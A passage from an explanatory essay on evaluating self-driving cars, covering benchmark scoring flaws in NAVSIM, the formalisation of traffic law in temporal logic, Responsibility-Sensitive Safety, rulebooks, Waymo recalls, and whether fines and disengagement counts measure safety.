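Song and colleagues tried to separate the two with human judgements. They paired each human drive with an alternative from a fixed library of paths and asked an annotator which was better. Lane keeping conflicted with progress in 663 test pairs, and the annotator preferred the human drive in 608 of them (92%). In some of the 663 pairs, the human left the lane to make more progress, while in others the human stayed in lane and the alternative left it to go faster. The annotator usually preferred the human drive in both situations, so the better choice depended on the scene and not on the lane score.

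In another 503 pairs, the two paths differed only in progress, and the human path was slower. The annotator preferred the human path in 304 of these (60%). EPDMS always ranks the faster path higher in such pairs, so its ranking matched the annotator's in the other 199.

All these test labels come from the paper's main author, who had more than five years of research experience in the field. The team shuffled the order of the paths, wrote a guideline, checked the labels against it, and discarded overly ambiguous pairs. But nobody measured whether a second expert would agree, and the annotator was also helping to argue that EPDMS misjudges these scenes. The 92% preference would probably hold up despite some disagreement between experts, but the 60% figure might not.

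The team also trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to replace the fixed formula, EPDMS, as the judge. Its inputs are the camera views, a map with the two paths drawn on it, and the paths' lane and progress scores. It agreed with the annotator on 76.0% of all test pairs, compared with 41.4% for EPDMS and 55.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without extra training. EPDMS did worse than chance, but the team had picked scenes where it expected the formula to go wrong, so the formula's accuracy in ordinary scenes could be much higher.

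The judge scored 76.0%, below the 78.2% it would have scored by always picking the human drive, which the annotator chose in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. It couldn't apply that rule directly because its input didn't identify the human's path. But it may have learned to recognise human paths, because the team labelled the human drive as better in every lane-versus-progress training pair without looking at each case. The judge also changed its answer in 18% of test pairs when the two paths swapped places.

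### Waiving the penalty when the human broke the rule

NAVSIM's second version has its own remedy, a filter that compares the planner with the recorded driver. Cao and colleagues added it so that planners would not lose points for errors in the map labels or for justified manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. The documentation of the open-source driving project Autoware, Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, gives the exact rule, which covers every part of the score except extended comfort:

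> filtered score = 1 if the human scored 0 on that part in that scene; otherwise the planner's own score

The filter fixes the van example. If the human went round the van and failed the lane test, every planner passes that test in that scene, and the plan that goes round wins because it makes more progress. This also weakens part of the case against EPDMS, because the formula in *DriveCritic* leaves the filter out. With the filter on, the human drive would score higher in every pair where the human left the lane to make progress. The filter would not help in pairs where the human was slow for a good reason, because a slow drive rarely scores exactly zero on progress. The progress test is then not waived, and the faster path still wins.

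Cao and colleagues warn that the filter may hide important failures, since human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety". If the driver in Las Vegas turned against the light, a planner can do the same in that scene without losing points. The filter also compares scores rather than manoeuvres, so if the human moved left to avoid a van, a planner that wanders to the right for no reason gets the same waiver. And if the human stayed in lane, a planner can still lose points for leaving a cyclist more room than the human did.

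NAVSIM uses the same code to simulate the human's recorded path and the planner's path. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) examined an installation where a software fault broke both simulations. The human and the planner then failed the same tests, and the filter turned the planner's failures into passes. As a result, a planner that ignored all other traffic outranked the human driver. With the filter off, the failures appeared as scores near zero. Once the fault was fixed, the human ranked above the planner again.

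Even without such a fault, scores from different papers may not be comparable. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses separate names for EPDMS results from before and after a correction to the filter. Cao and colleagues advise researchers to submit to the official leaderboard, partly because switching the filter on or off changes the score.

The filter also needs a recording of a human driving in the same situation, which is available for every scene in a benchmark but not for a car on the road. An agent trained on filtered scores still has to learn which features of a scene justify leaving the lane.

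### A planner that outscored the human driver

In September 2026 a planner beat the human driver on the original PDM score, 95.3 to 94.8. Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026) first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher agent that had exact information about its surroundings. A second network, given only camera images, then learned to copy the teacher's paths. Neither learned from human paths, although the recordings supplied the scenes and target locations.

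The teacher's reward still includes shaping for lane keeping. It gives 0.5 for reaching a goal and subtracts 1 for a collision. Every fifth of a second, it adds 1/110 times the product of six scores between 0 and 1, two of which concern the lane centre and crossing lanes. A lane score of zero for four seconds, or 20 steps, would therefore lose at most 20/110, about 0.18. This is less than the 0.5 for reaching a goal, so the teacher can still gain by going round an obstacle if it would otherwise miss its goal.

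DriveZero-Scale is the version trained with extra simulated scenes. The version without them tied with the human at 94.8. The parts of the PDM score show where DriveZero-Scale's lead came from.

| Part | Human driver | DriveZero-Scale |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 100 | 99.2 |
| Drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
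| **PDM score** | **94.8** | **95.3** |

The planner beat the human only on progress. Progress has a weight of 5/12, so the planner's five extra points there added about 2.1 to its total. It lost roughly 1.6 of that through collisions, driving outside the drivable area and short times to collision, so it finished 0.5 ahead. The human lost almost no points except on progress, where a shortfall of 12.5 points, multiplied by 5/12, accounts for the 5.2-point gap between the human's score of 94.8 and 100.

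Under this formula, the human lost points mainly for covering less ground than PDM-Closed would have. Sometimes that is a real fault. Xiaomi EV shows scenes where the driver hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear, while the planner moves off smoothly. But in most of the *DriveCritic* pairs that differed only in progress, the annotator preferred the slower human drive. We can't tell from the PDM score how much of DriveZero's extra progress came from scenes where the human was needlessly slow and how much came from scenes where the slower drive was better.

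The collision figures are also hard to compare. The human's perfect score comes from a real drive, in which other people reacted to the human's car. They cannot react to the planner, so it may hit a car that would have braked for it on a real road. This favours the human. On the other hand, the human driver was not trying to maximise the PDM score, while the planner proposes 64 paths and picks the one with the highest predicted PDM score, using a scorer trained on the benchmark's own measurements.

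The result does show that a camera-based planner can produce four-second paths close to human standards on these measures without copying human drivers. The teacher also beat the recorded human on longer, 15-second drives in the nuPlan simulator, by 0.5 to 4.0 points when the other traffic replayed its recorded movements. The team has driven a version of the teacher on a crowded city road but reports no comparison with human drivers there. The PDM score also has no lane test, so the win over the human doesn't show when DriveZero leaves its lane.

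The teacher's reward has no term for red lights. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi EV added one, and the agent's rate of red-light violations, counted only where the human had complied, fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. All six of its nuPlan scores also fell, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points, because nuPlan does not count red-light violations. A developer who chose between the two agents by nuPlan score would have picked the one with nearly twice the violation rate.

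## What is lost when traffic law is written as code?

Stopping at a red light is one of the easier traffic rules to write as a reward, because a simulator always has the light's colour and the position of the stop line. Much of the rest of traffic law is harder to translate, because legislators wrote it for people and relied on them to notice when a rule did not fit the situation.

### Gaps that drivers fill

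The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of law open texture. His example, developed in *The Concept of Law* (1961), was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a family car. It is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car, and a dictionary won't settle the question. Hart thought better drafting could not remove the problem, because legislators can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet hasn't yet weighed the quiet against the pleasure of children in toy cars. A park keeper or a court has to do that when a child brings a toy car to the park.

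A reward function must specify what counts as a vehicle before training starts. If nobody thinks about toy cars, whether they count depends on how a programmer happened to define "vehicle".

Traffic law leaves less to interpretation than most law, because drivers have to know within a second or two what other people will do. Dutch traffic rules, for example, are mostly concrete, but some still need interpretation. Drivers must keep as far to the right as possible, though not so far that they scrape the kerb, and must give way to people who have difficulty walking. They must also stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. A programmer could define "reasonably" as braking at no more than 3 m/s², or no more than 4 m/s², and Dutch law does not specify which. Leaving reaction time aside, a car at 50 km/h needs 32 metres to stop under the first limit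 and 24 metres under the second, so a car 28 metres from the line may drive on under the first but must stop under the second.

Some exceptions to a traffic rule are not written in the rule itself. A Dutch driver may pass a red light, if it is safe to do so, to get an injured person to hospital, because a general principle excuses offences that protect a legitimate interest. Other breaches remain illegal, but hardly anyone minds them. For example, a driver might pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming the other way, even though the markings forbid a lane change.

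Rules can also conflict. Drivers must not block a junction, but they must stop in one if a police officer tells them to. Dutch law settles many such conflicts with an explicit ranking. Temporary signs override permanent ones, traffic lights override signs about who gives way, and an authorised official's instructions override signs and rules alike. Logicians can turn a ranking like this into explicit exceptions:

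> keep to the rightmost lane, unless there is a traffic jam on a motorway or an official directs otherwise

This works well for exceptions that somebody can list. But Dutch law also has a general ban on causing danger or obstructing traffic, which acts as an exception to every specific rule. No programmer can list in advance all the situations in which keeping right would be dangerous.

In 2015, police in California stopped a Google test car under a general clause of this kind. Google had capped its cars at 25 mph for safety, and this one was doing 24 in a 35 mph zone with a queue of traffic behind it. It was well within the speed limit, but California also forbids driving so slowly that it impedes normal traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safety. An agent whose reward penalizes speeding but not obstruction would have no reason to drive faster.

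### One rule in temporal logic

Researchers who translate traffic law for machines often use temporal logic, a notation for statements about when things are true. It has symbols for "always", "until" and "at some time in the past". Metric temporal logic adds durations, so a rule can refer to a period such as the last three seconds.

The German rule on following distance is a good one to translate because it looks simple. As a rule, a driver must stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Althoff and colleagues included it in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), a set of motorway rules. A first attempt might be:

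> always: if a vehicle is ahead in the same lane, then the gap ≥ the safe distance

This already assumes a definition of "ahead". A car changing lanes is in two lanes at once, so the programmer has to choose whether it counts as ahead when its wheel touches the line, when its centre crosses, or only when it is fully across. The German text doesn't need to define this, because a driver will start making room when the indicator comes on.

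The formula also makes innocent drivers into offenders. If another car cuts in 20 metres ahead, the driver behind breaks the rule at that instant without having done anything. The German text covers this with the words "as a rule". Maierhofer and colleagues replace those words with a grace period:

> always: if a vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and it did not cut in during the last T seconds, then the gap ≥ the safe distance

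Somebody has to choose T. Suppose the safe distance is 40 metres and the current gap is 20. If T is three seconds and the other car holds its speed, the driver must brake steadily at about 4.4 m/s² to restore the safe distance, hard enough to alarm whoever is behind. If T is five seconds, 1.6 m/s² is enough. A short grace period therefore causes the sudden braking that the next sentence of the German law prohibits.

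That sentence forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. Maierhofer and colleagues translate it into thresholds for how hard a car brakes, taking account of the vehicle ahead of it. A threshold is easy to check, but "compelling reason" could cover a tyre in the road, smoke, or a child on the hard shoulder. Each of these needs its own condition in the formula and a way for the car to detect it.

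Requiring a safe gap "always" is also a choice, because taken literally it makes a gap that is ten centimetres short for a tenth of a second a violation, just like a minute of tailgating. Some researchers have therefore used signal temporal logic, which, as *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) notes, measures how far a rule is satisfied and not just whether it is. A gap five metres too short then scores −5. This score could be used directly in a reward function, but the standard version scores "always" by the worst moment of the drive. Once an agent has been ten metres too close, it can stay nine metres too close for the rest of the journey without lowering its score.

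The formula still contains the phrase "safe distance", which needs assumptions about reaction times and brakes. So formalizing two sentences of German law requires at least five decisions that the text leaves open. None of these decisions is unreasonable, and writing them down has advantages. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states with clocks attached, and running several together to find rules that conflict. The same format would let a car report which rule it broke and why. It would also help developers of trained networks, who need an explicit version of the law to test their networks against.

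But progress has been slow. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes an early project that formalised three German overtaking rules and checked them with a theorem prover. In 2020, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* found no comprehensive formal rule set in the literature. More recent work tries to speed up the translation. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites a 2024 framework that uses a large language model to turn traffic rules into metric temporal logic, but the law still doesn't specify a value for T.

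### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to define "safe distance" comes from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care. It rests on five rules that they regard as common sense:

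- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

For the first rule, they calculate the gap that a car needs if the one in front brakes as hard as it can:

> safe gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at rate b or harder. The car in front brakes at rate B at most. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the braking distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

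Suppose both cars are going 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The safe gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If the gap falls below this, the car behind has one second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. As long as the assumptions hold, a car that does this will never run into the one in front. RSS has similar formulas for sideways distances. If every car obeyed all these rules, no car would cause a collision.

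The most common objection is that the result depends mostly on the assumptions. The table changes only b, how hard the car behind can be relied on to brake. The last column shows the number of 4.5-metre cars that could pass along one lane in an hour if they all kept exactly the resulting gap.

| Braking of the car behind (b) | Safe gap at 72 km/h | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,180 |
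| 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1,760 |
| 8 m/s² | 26.3 m | 2,340 |

The cautious setting's 56-metre gap is too long for heavy traffic, when a motorway lane carries around 2,000 cars an hour. Other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the car would keep dropping back to restore it. German drivers learn to leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h. At 72 km/h that is 36 metres, which is close to the middle row.

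Mobileye replies that regulators and the public should choose the values, and that the formula at least makes the choice explicit, whereas the phrase "safe distance" hides it. This is a fair answer, but it returns the question to the people whose law didn't settle it. IEEE 2846, an industry standard published in 2022 that grew partly out of this work, lists the kinds of assumption a safety model has to make, such as how hard other vehicles might brake, but leaves others to choose the values.

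The safe gap may also be too short. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, pointed out that braking depends on the slope, the bend, the tyres and the road surface, and that these can change during an emergency stop. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 m/s² while the car in front still brakes at 8 m/s², the safe gap in the example grows to 77 metres. They extended the formula to cover some cases that the original missed. Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, so this was partly a correction from inside. But they also found that a car that assumes the worst about every factor can hardly use the road, and that in some conditions no guarantee is possible.

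Another criticism is that RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, while people also want the car to avoid crashes that others cause. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that no car can guarantee this, since one that is boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it. Their fifth rule does require a car to avoid a crash when it can. Their third rule also goes beyond the letter of the law, because it requires a car with right of way to brake for one that fails to yield.

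RSS is a constraint on what the car may do, and other software chooses among the safe actions. Most traffic rules are less absolute than the ban on hitting people, and a car sometimes has to break one of them to obey another.

### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues (2019) addressed such conflicts in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, a method they used on cars at the self-driving company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule is a formula that scores how badly a complete drive violates it, with zero for full compliance. The rules are ranked by priority but have no weights. Plan A is better than plan B if, for every rule on which A does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked rule.

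Consider again a car behind a cyclist, with three possible plans and invented scores:

| Rule, highest priority first | Squeeze past | Go wide | Wait behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hit anyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave cyclists 1.5 m | 0.7 m short | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 4 s | 0 |
| Avoid delay | 0 | 0 | 40 s |

Squeezing past is the worst plan because it breaks the highest-ranking rule on which the plans differ. In a weighted reward, enough saved time could make up for this, but here no amount can. Of the other two plans, waiting is better because staying in lane ranks above avoiding delay, and it would still be better if the delay were 40 minutes. The designer could swap the two rules, but then the car would cross the line even to save half a second.

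One objection to a strict ranking is that it rules out weighted trade-offs that people would make. They would accept driving over the lane line for four seconds to save 40 seconds, but not to save one. A rulebook can allow for this in several ways, such as combining two rules into a single weighted rule, or letting the lane rule score zero when the oncoming lane is empty. Both bring back the decisions that the ranking was supposed to avoid, but only for minor rules, so the designer still doesn't have to weigh hitting the cyclist against anything else.

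Censi and colleagues also let designers leave two rules unranked, for instance where countries disagree about them. This reflects what the law has not settled, but it means that for some pairs of plans, neither ranks above the other. A regulator or manufacturer can add the missing priorities later without changing the existing ones, but someone has to add them before the car drives, because it must choose a plan.

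Researchers can test whether a ranking matches what people want. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou and colleagues (2021) built 92 simulated traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it, and asked people which they preferred. They then compared a handwritten rulebook of 14 rules with models trained on the answers. The rulebook was only somewhat less accurate than the models, and its mistakes suggested ways to improve the rules. This is encouraging, though the scenarios covered a limited range of driving and people judged them from outside the car.

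### Waymo and the school buses

A ranking also depends on the facts the software feeds into it, as a recall of Waymo's robotaxis shows. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is back in. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then set off too early.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator. The driving software has features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of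 the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the road.

"Don't hold up a bus" and "stay stopped for a school bus" are both sensible rules, and every licensed driver is supposed to know which takes priority. The software already had features to avoid holding up buses before August, and they hadn't caused this behaviour. Apparently the wrong priority did no harm until the new predictions brought the two rules into conflict. Someone checking only the rules might not have noticed anything wrong.

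The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, it installed new software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. NHTSA had already opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October after media reports. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, later wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and asked whether a recall would follow. In one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

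The incidents continued after the update. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the filing, in which the agency says that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total is not public. Waymo says police have not cited its cars since March.

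NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed, and the fact that "a majority" of incidents came after it is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. The fault was active for about eight weeks before the fix was complete, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If ten incidents had occurred in the first period and eleven in the second, most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by about four-fifths. The later incidents do show that the update did not end the problem.

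At least one of them had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, the car was the first vehicle to stop. Its system then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A count of violations would include this one, although the software had stopped the car as the law requires and a person had then given it the wrong answer.

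### Closed lanes and police signals

In other recalls, it is hard to tell whether the software had the wrong priorities or failed to recognise the situation. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area passed between the cones that closed off a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes the problem to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. A car with the first fault recognises the cones but drives through them to avoid something else, because its rules are in the wrong order, while a car with the second applies the right rules to the wrong facts. Waymo's remedy addressed both faults, and all the affected vehicles had it by 29 June.

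Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to recall documents summarised in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California then barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, which apparently cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced that recall. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

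California's decision also followed an incident in which a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock, where police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls also being confused by a first rolling roadblock, but slowing down anyway because a police car swerving with its lights on was clearly a signal not to pass. Officers can improvise a speed limit this way because they expect drivers to work out what they want.

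The second November recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo car. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the car had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo had completed a software update for it on 6 November.

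Waymo has not published how its software represents an officer's signal, but temporal logic shows how easily this could go wrong. Here are two translations of "obey a signal to stop":

> always: if an officer is signalling stop, the car is stationary

> always: if an officer signals stop, the car is stationary until the officer signals go

The two agree as long as the officer stays in view. If a lorry passes in front of the officer, the first lets the car move and the second keeps it waiting. But if the officer gets into a patrol car and leaves, the second keeps the car at the junction indefinitely. Dutch law gives an official's instructions priority over signs and rules, but that ranking alone does not determine how long an instruction lasts.

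The public record does not show that a reward function was at fault in any of these cases. The filings describe priorities, predictions and recognition, each of which could come from handwritten code, training on human driving, or reinforcement learning. They also show that a company with years of experience and thousands of vehicles still discovers exceptions and conflicts between rules when its cars encounter them on the road.

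### A standard instead of a rule

Legislators can avoid some of this by setting a standard, which describes how good the driving must be and leaves the details for later. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this by requiring the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for a level of safety at least as high as that of "careful and competent" human drivers. British courts already use almost the same words for people, since careless driving means driving below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver.

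A standard works well in situations that nobody foresaw. British rules don't have to mention rolling roadblocks for people to agree that a careful driver would stay behind the police. A standard also removes the incentive to follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, because it has so little wording to follow. And it requires better driving than the human average, which includes drivers who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones.

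But nobody can train an agent on the words "careful and competent". Developers still need formulas or examples, and they will have to guess which ones an assessor will accept. Under a detailed rule, they know in advance what counts as a violation. The standard moves the decisions about T and b from the legislature to the engineers who build a car and the officials who approve it. They may be the right people to make these decisions, provided that the officials can see what the engineers chose.

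The standard is not yet in full use. The government asked for evidence on the safety principles in summer 2025 and planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027. To count as driving legally under the Act, a vehicle must have an "acceptably low" risk of committing a traffic infraction, rather than no risk, so someone will have to decide which infractions to count and how many are acceptable.

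## Do fines and violation counts measure safety?

Traffic law already sets fines for many violations, so a designer could copy the official penalties into the reward function instead of guessing how many points an agent should lose for running a red light. Knox and colleagues found several problems with this idea. Besides paying fines, drivers can lose hours to the police and the courts or go to prison, and these penalties have no common unit. They also leave out the harm a violation does to other people and the cost of enforcing the law. A designer who adds these has to check that the collision term doesn't already cover them. Someone must also encode the laws and penalties of every region where the car will drive.

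### Using the fine as a reward term

Suppose a car can save one minute by making a prohibited turn. The value of time, the fine, the chance of getting caught and the risk of death in this table are all invented. The value of a life comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department has since raised that value from $11.6 million for 2020 to $14.2 million for 2025.

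| Effect of the turn | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 1 minute at $18 an hour | +$0.30 |
| Average fine | $200, once in 1,000 violations | −$0.20 |
| Expected deaths | $14.2 million × 1 in 10 million | −$1.42 |

An agent that counts only time and fines gains ten cents by making the turn, so training will favour it. The expected harm is nearly five times the value of the minute saved. (With the 2020 figure, the harm would be $1.16, still far more than the gain.) A fleet that made the turn once on each of a million trips a month would pay $200,000 a month in fines and kill somebody about every ten months. For the average fine per violation to match the expected harm, the state would have to charge $1,420 or catch one violation in 141.

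A simulator detects every violation, so the designer could instead subtract the full $200 each time. The agent would then wait 11 hours behind a broken-down van before crossing a solid line. If crossing were as risky as the turn, a penalty equal to the harm would make the agent wait less than five minutes.

Neither version adjusts to how dangerous the situation is. On an empty road at dawn, the turn might carry a one-in-a-billion risk of death, worth 1.4 cents. Outside a school at closing time, the risk might be a thousand times higher, worth $14.20. Some places raise fines near schools, but no schedule of fines changes with the risk from moment to moment.

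### Do people treat fines as prices?

Human drivers face the same fines, but many would still obey the sign for other reasons, such as habit, conscience, points on their licence and fear of a crash. Legislators can set a fairly low fine because drivers have these reasons to obey too.

The best-known evidence that a fine can weaken those other reasons comes from day-care centres. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private centres in the Israeli city of Haifa over 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind when they came late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected ten or more minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated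 from the study's data:

| Period | Six centres with a fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had been unsure what would happen if they were late too often, and that the fine led them to believe the worst consequence was a 10-shekel charge. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine works this way, and they expect a very large one would have stopped the lateness.

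The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted in *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, looked into the study's data collection and found that nobody had checked the research assistants' records. In response to such doubts, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment at ten centres whose managers agreed to take calls from Rubinstein. Lateness rose again where there was a fine, most among families who had often been late before, but the same two researchers ran both studies. In online survey experiments from 2020, people who imagined themselves in a similar situation said they would be late less often when there was a fine, as ordinary deterrence theory predicts. What people say in a survey may differ from what they do, so this doesn't refute the field studies, but it is a reason not to treat the effect as a general law.

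Drivers also slow down where they are likely to get caught. De Pauw and colleagues measured speeds around two new fixed cameras on Belgian motorways and reported in 2014 that drivers slowed by about 6 km/h at the cameras, but speeds a few kilometres before and after hardly changed. A camera at a dangerous spot can still save lives, but it doesn't make people drive more slowly in general.

A driving agent has no conscience that a fine could weaken, so from the start of training it only weighs the penalty against the reward it could gain by breaking the rule. This is true whether or not the day-care studies are right. If the agent loses reward only for fines and can recognise a speed camera, its best policy is to slow down for the camera and speed up afterwards. A designer who copies the fine from the law therefore leaves out most of what makes the fine work on people.

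### Who gets the ticket when nobody is driving?

Until this year, police in California wrote tickets for moving violations only to drivers, so driverless cars got none. A designer who wanted to base a reward on the state's penalties for these cars would have had little to copy. A spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the Miami Herald that new rules would close this gap.

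Since 1 July 2026, an officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the company 72 hours to send the notice to the department, or 24 hours if the officer believed the car was putting people at risk. The notice itself carries no fine. According to a DMV statement in The Washington Times (2026), the department investigates, decides what the company must fix, and may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if it can't fix the problem.

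The DMV previously had only the last two of these powers, and it seldom used them. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists the smaller steps now available, such as cutting a company's fleet, its hours or the types of road it may use. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November.

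Other places make a company answerable for the driving. Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator when police enforce traffic rules, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes an authorised company responsible for how each self-driving vehicle drives.

Holding the company responsible makes sense because only the company can change the software, but it makes the official penalty even less useful as a reward. In California, the fine for the illegal turn in the example would be zero. The real penalty would be a slightly higher chance that the DMV restricts the whole fleet months later, and nobody can say how much to subtract for one turn. The penalty affects the cars only if the company's engineers respond to it.

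### Counting disengagements

If penalties don't measure safety, regulators can try counting events. From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, times when the system fails or the safety driver takes over for safety reasons. People then compared companies by miles driven per disengagement.

Knox and colleagues criticize miles per disengagement because it doesn't account for how difficult the roads were, which version of the software was driving, or how bad the outcome would have been if the driver hadn't stepped in. It also depends on the safety driver's habits. Suppose a car gets into 100 doubtful situations in 100,000 miles, and four of them would end in a crash if nobody intervened. A nervous driver takes over in all 100, which gives 1,000 miles per disengagement and no crashes. A relaxed driver takes over in 20 and prevents two of the four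 crashes. The same software now has 5,000 miles per disengagement and one crash every 50,000 miles. Looking at disengagements and crashes together helps, because a habit that improves one rate tends to worsen the other.

The DMV said the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) also notes that the reporting requirement did not apply to commercial service. The reports for the year to November 2025 covered about 9 million test miles but left out Waymo's commercial driving, which came to 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025.

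The new regulations ended disengagement reports in April 2026. The DMV agreed with commenters who said that companies were reporting many routine deactivations that had nothing to do with safety. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the replacements:

| What companies report | With a safety driver | Driverless testing | Commercial robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes and miles driven | Yes | Yes | Yes |
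| Police notices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard braking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cars stuck in a traffic lane | No | Yes | Yes |
| Takeovers after a system failure | Yes | No | No |

These measures are more specific than disengagements, but they would still make poor targets. Hard braking, for example, means slowing by at least 3 m/s, at more than 5 m/s² for half a second or longer, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher. A company could keep its cars out of this count by limiting their braking to 4.9 m/s². From 35 mph, such a car would need 25 metres to stop, compared with 15 metres at 8 m/s², and might hit a child it could have avoided by braking harder. The DMV asks companies to report what triggered the braking, which should help the agency tell good emergency stops from needless ones.

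### Counting crashes and deaths

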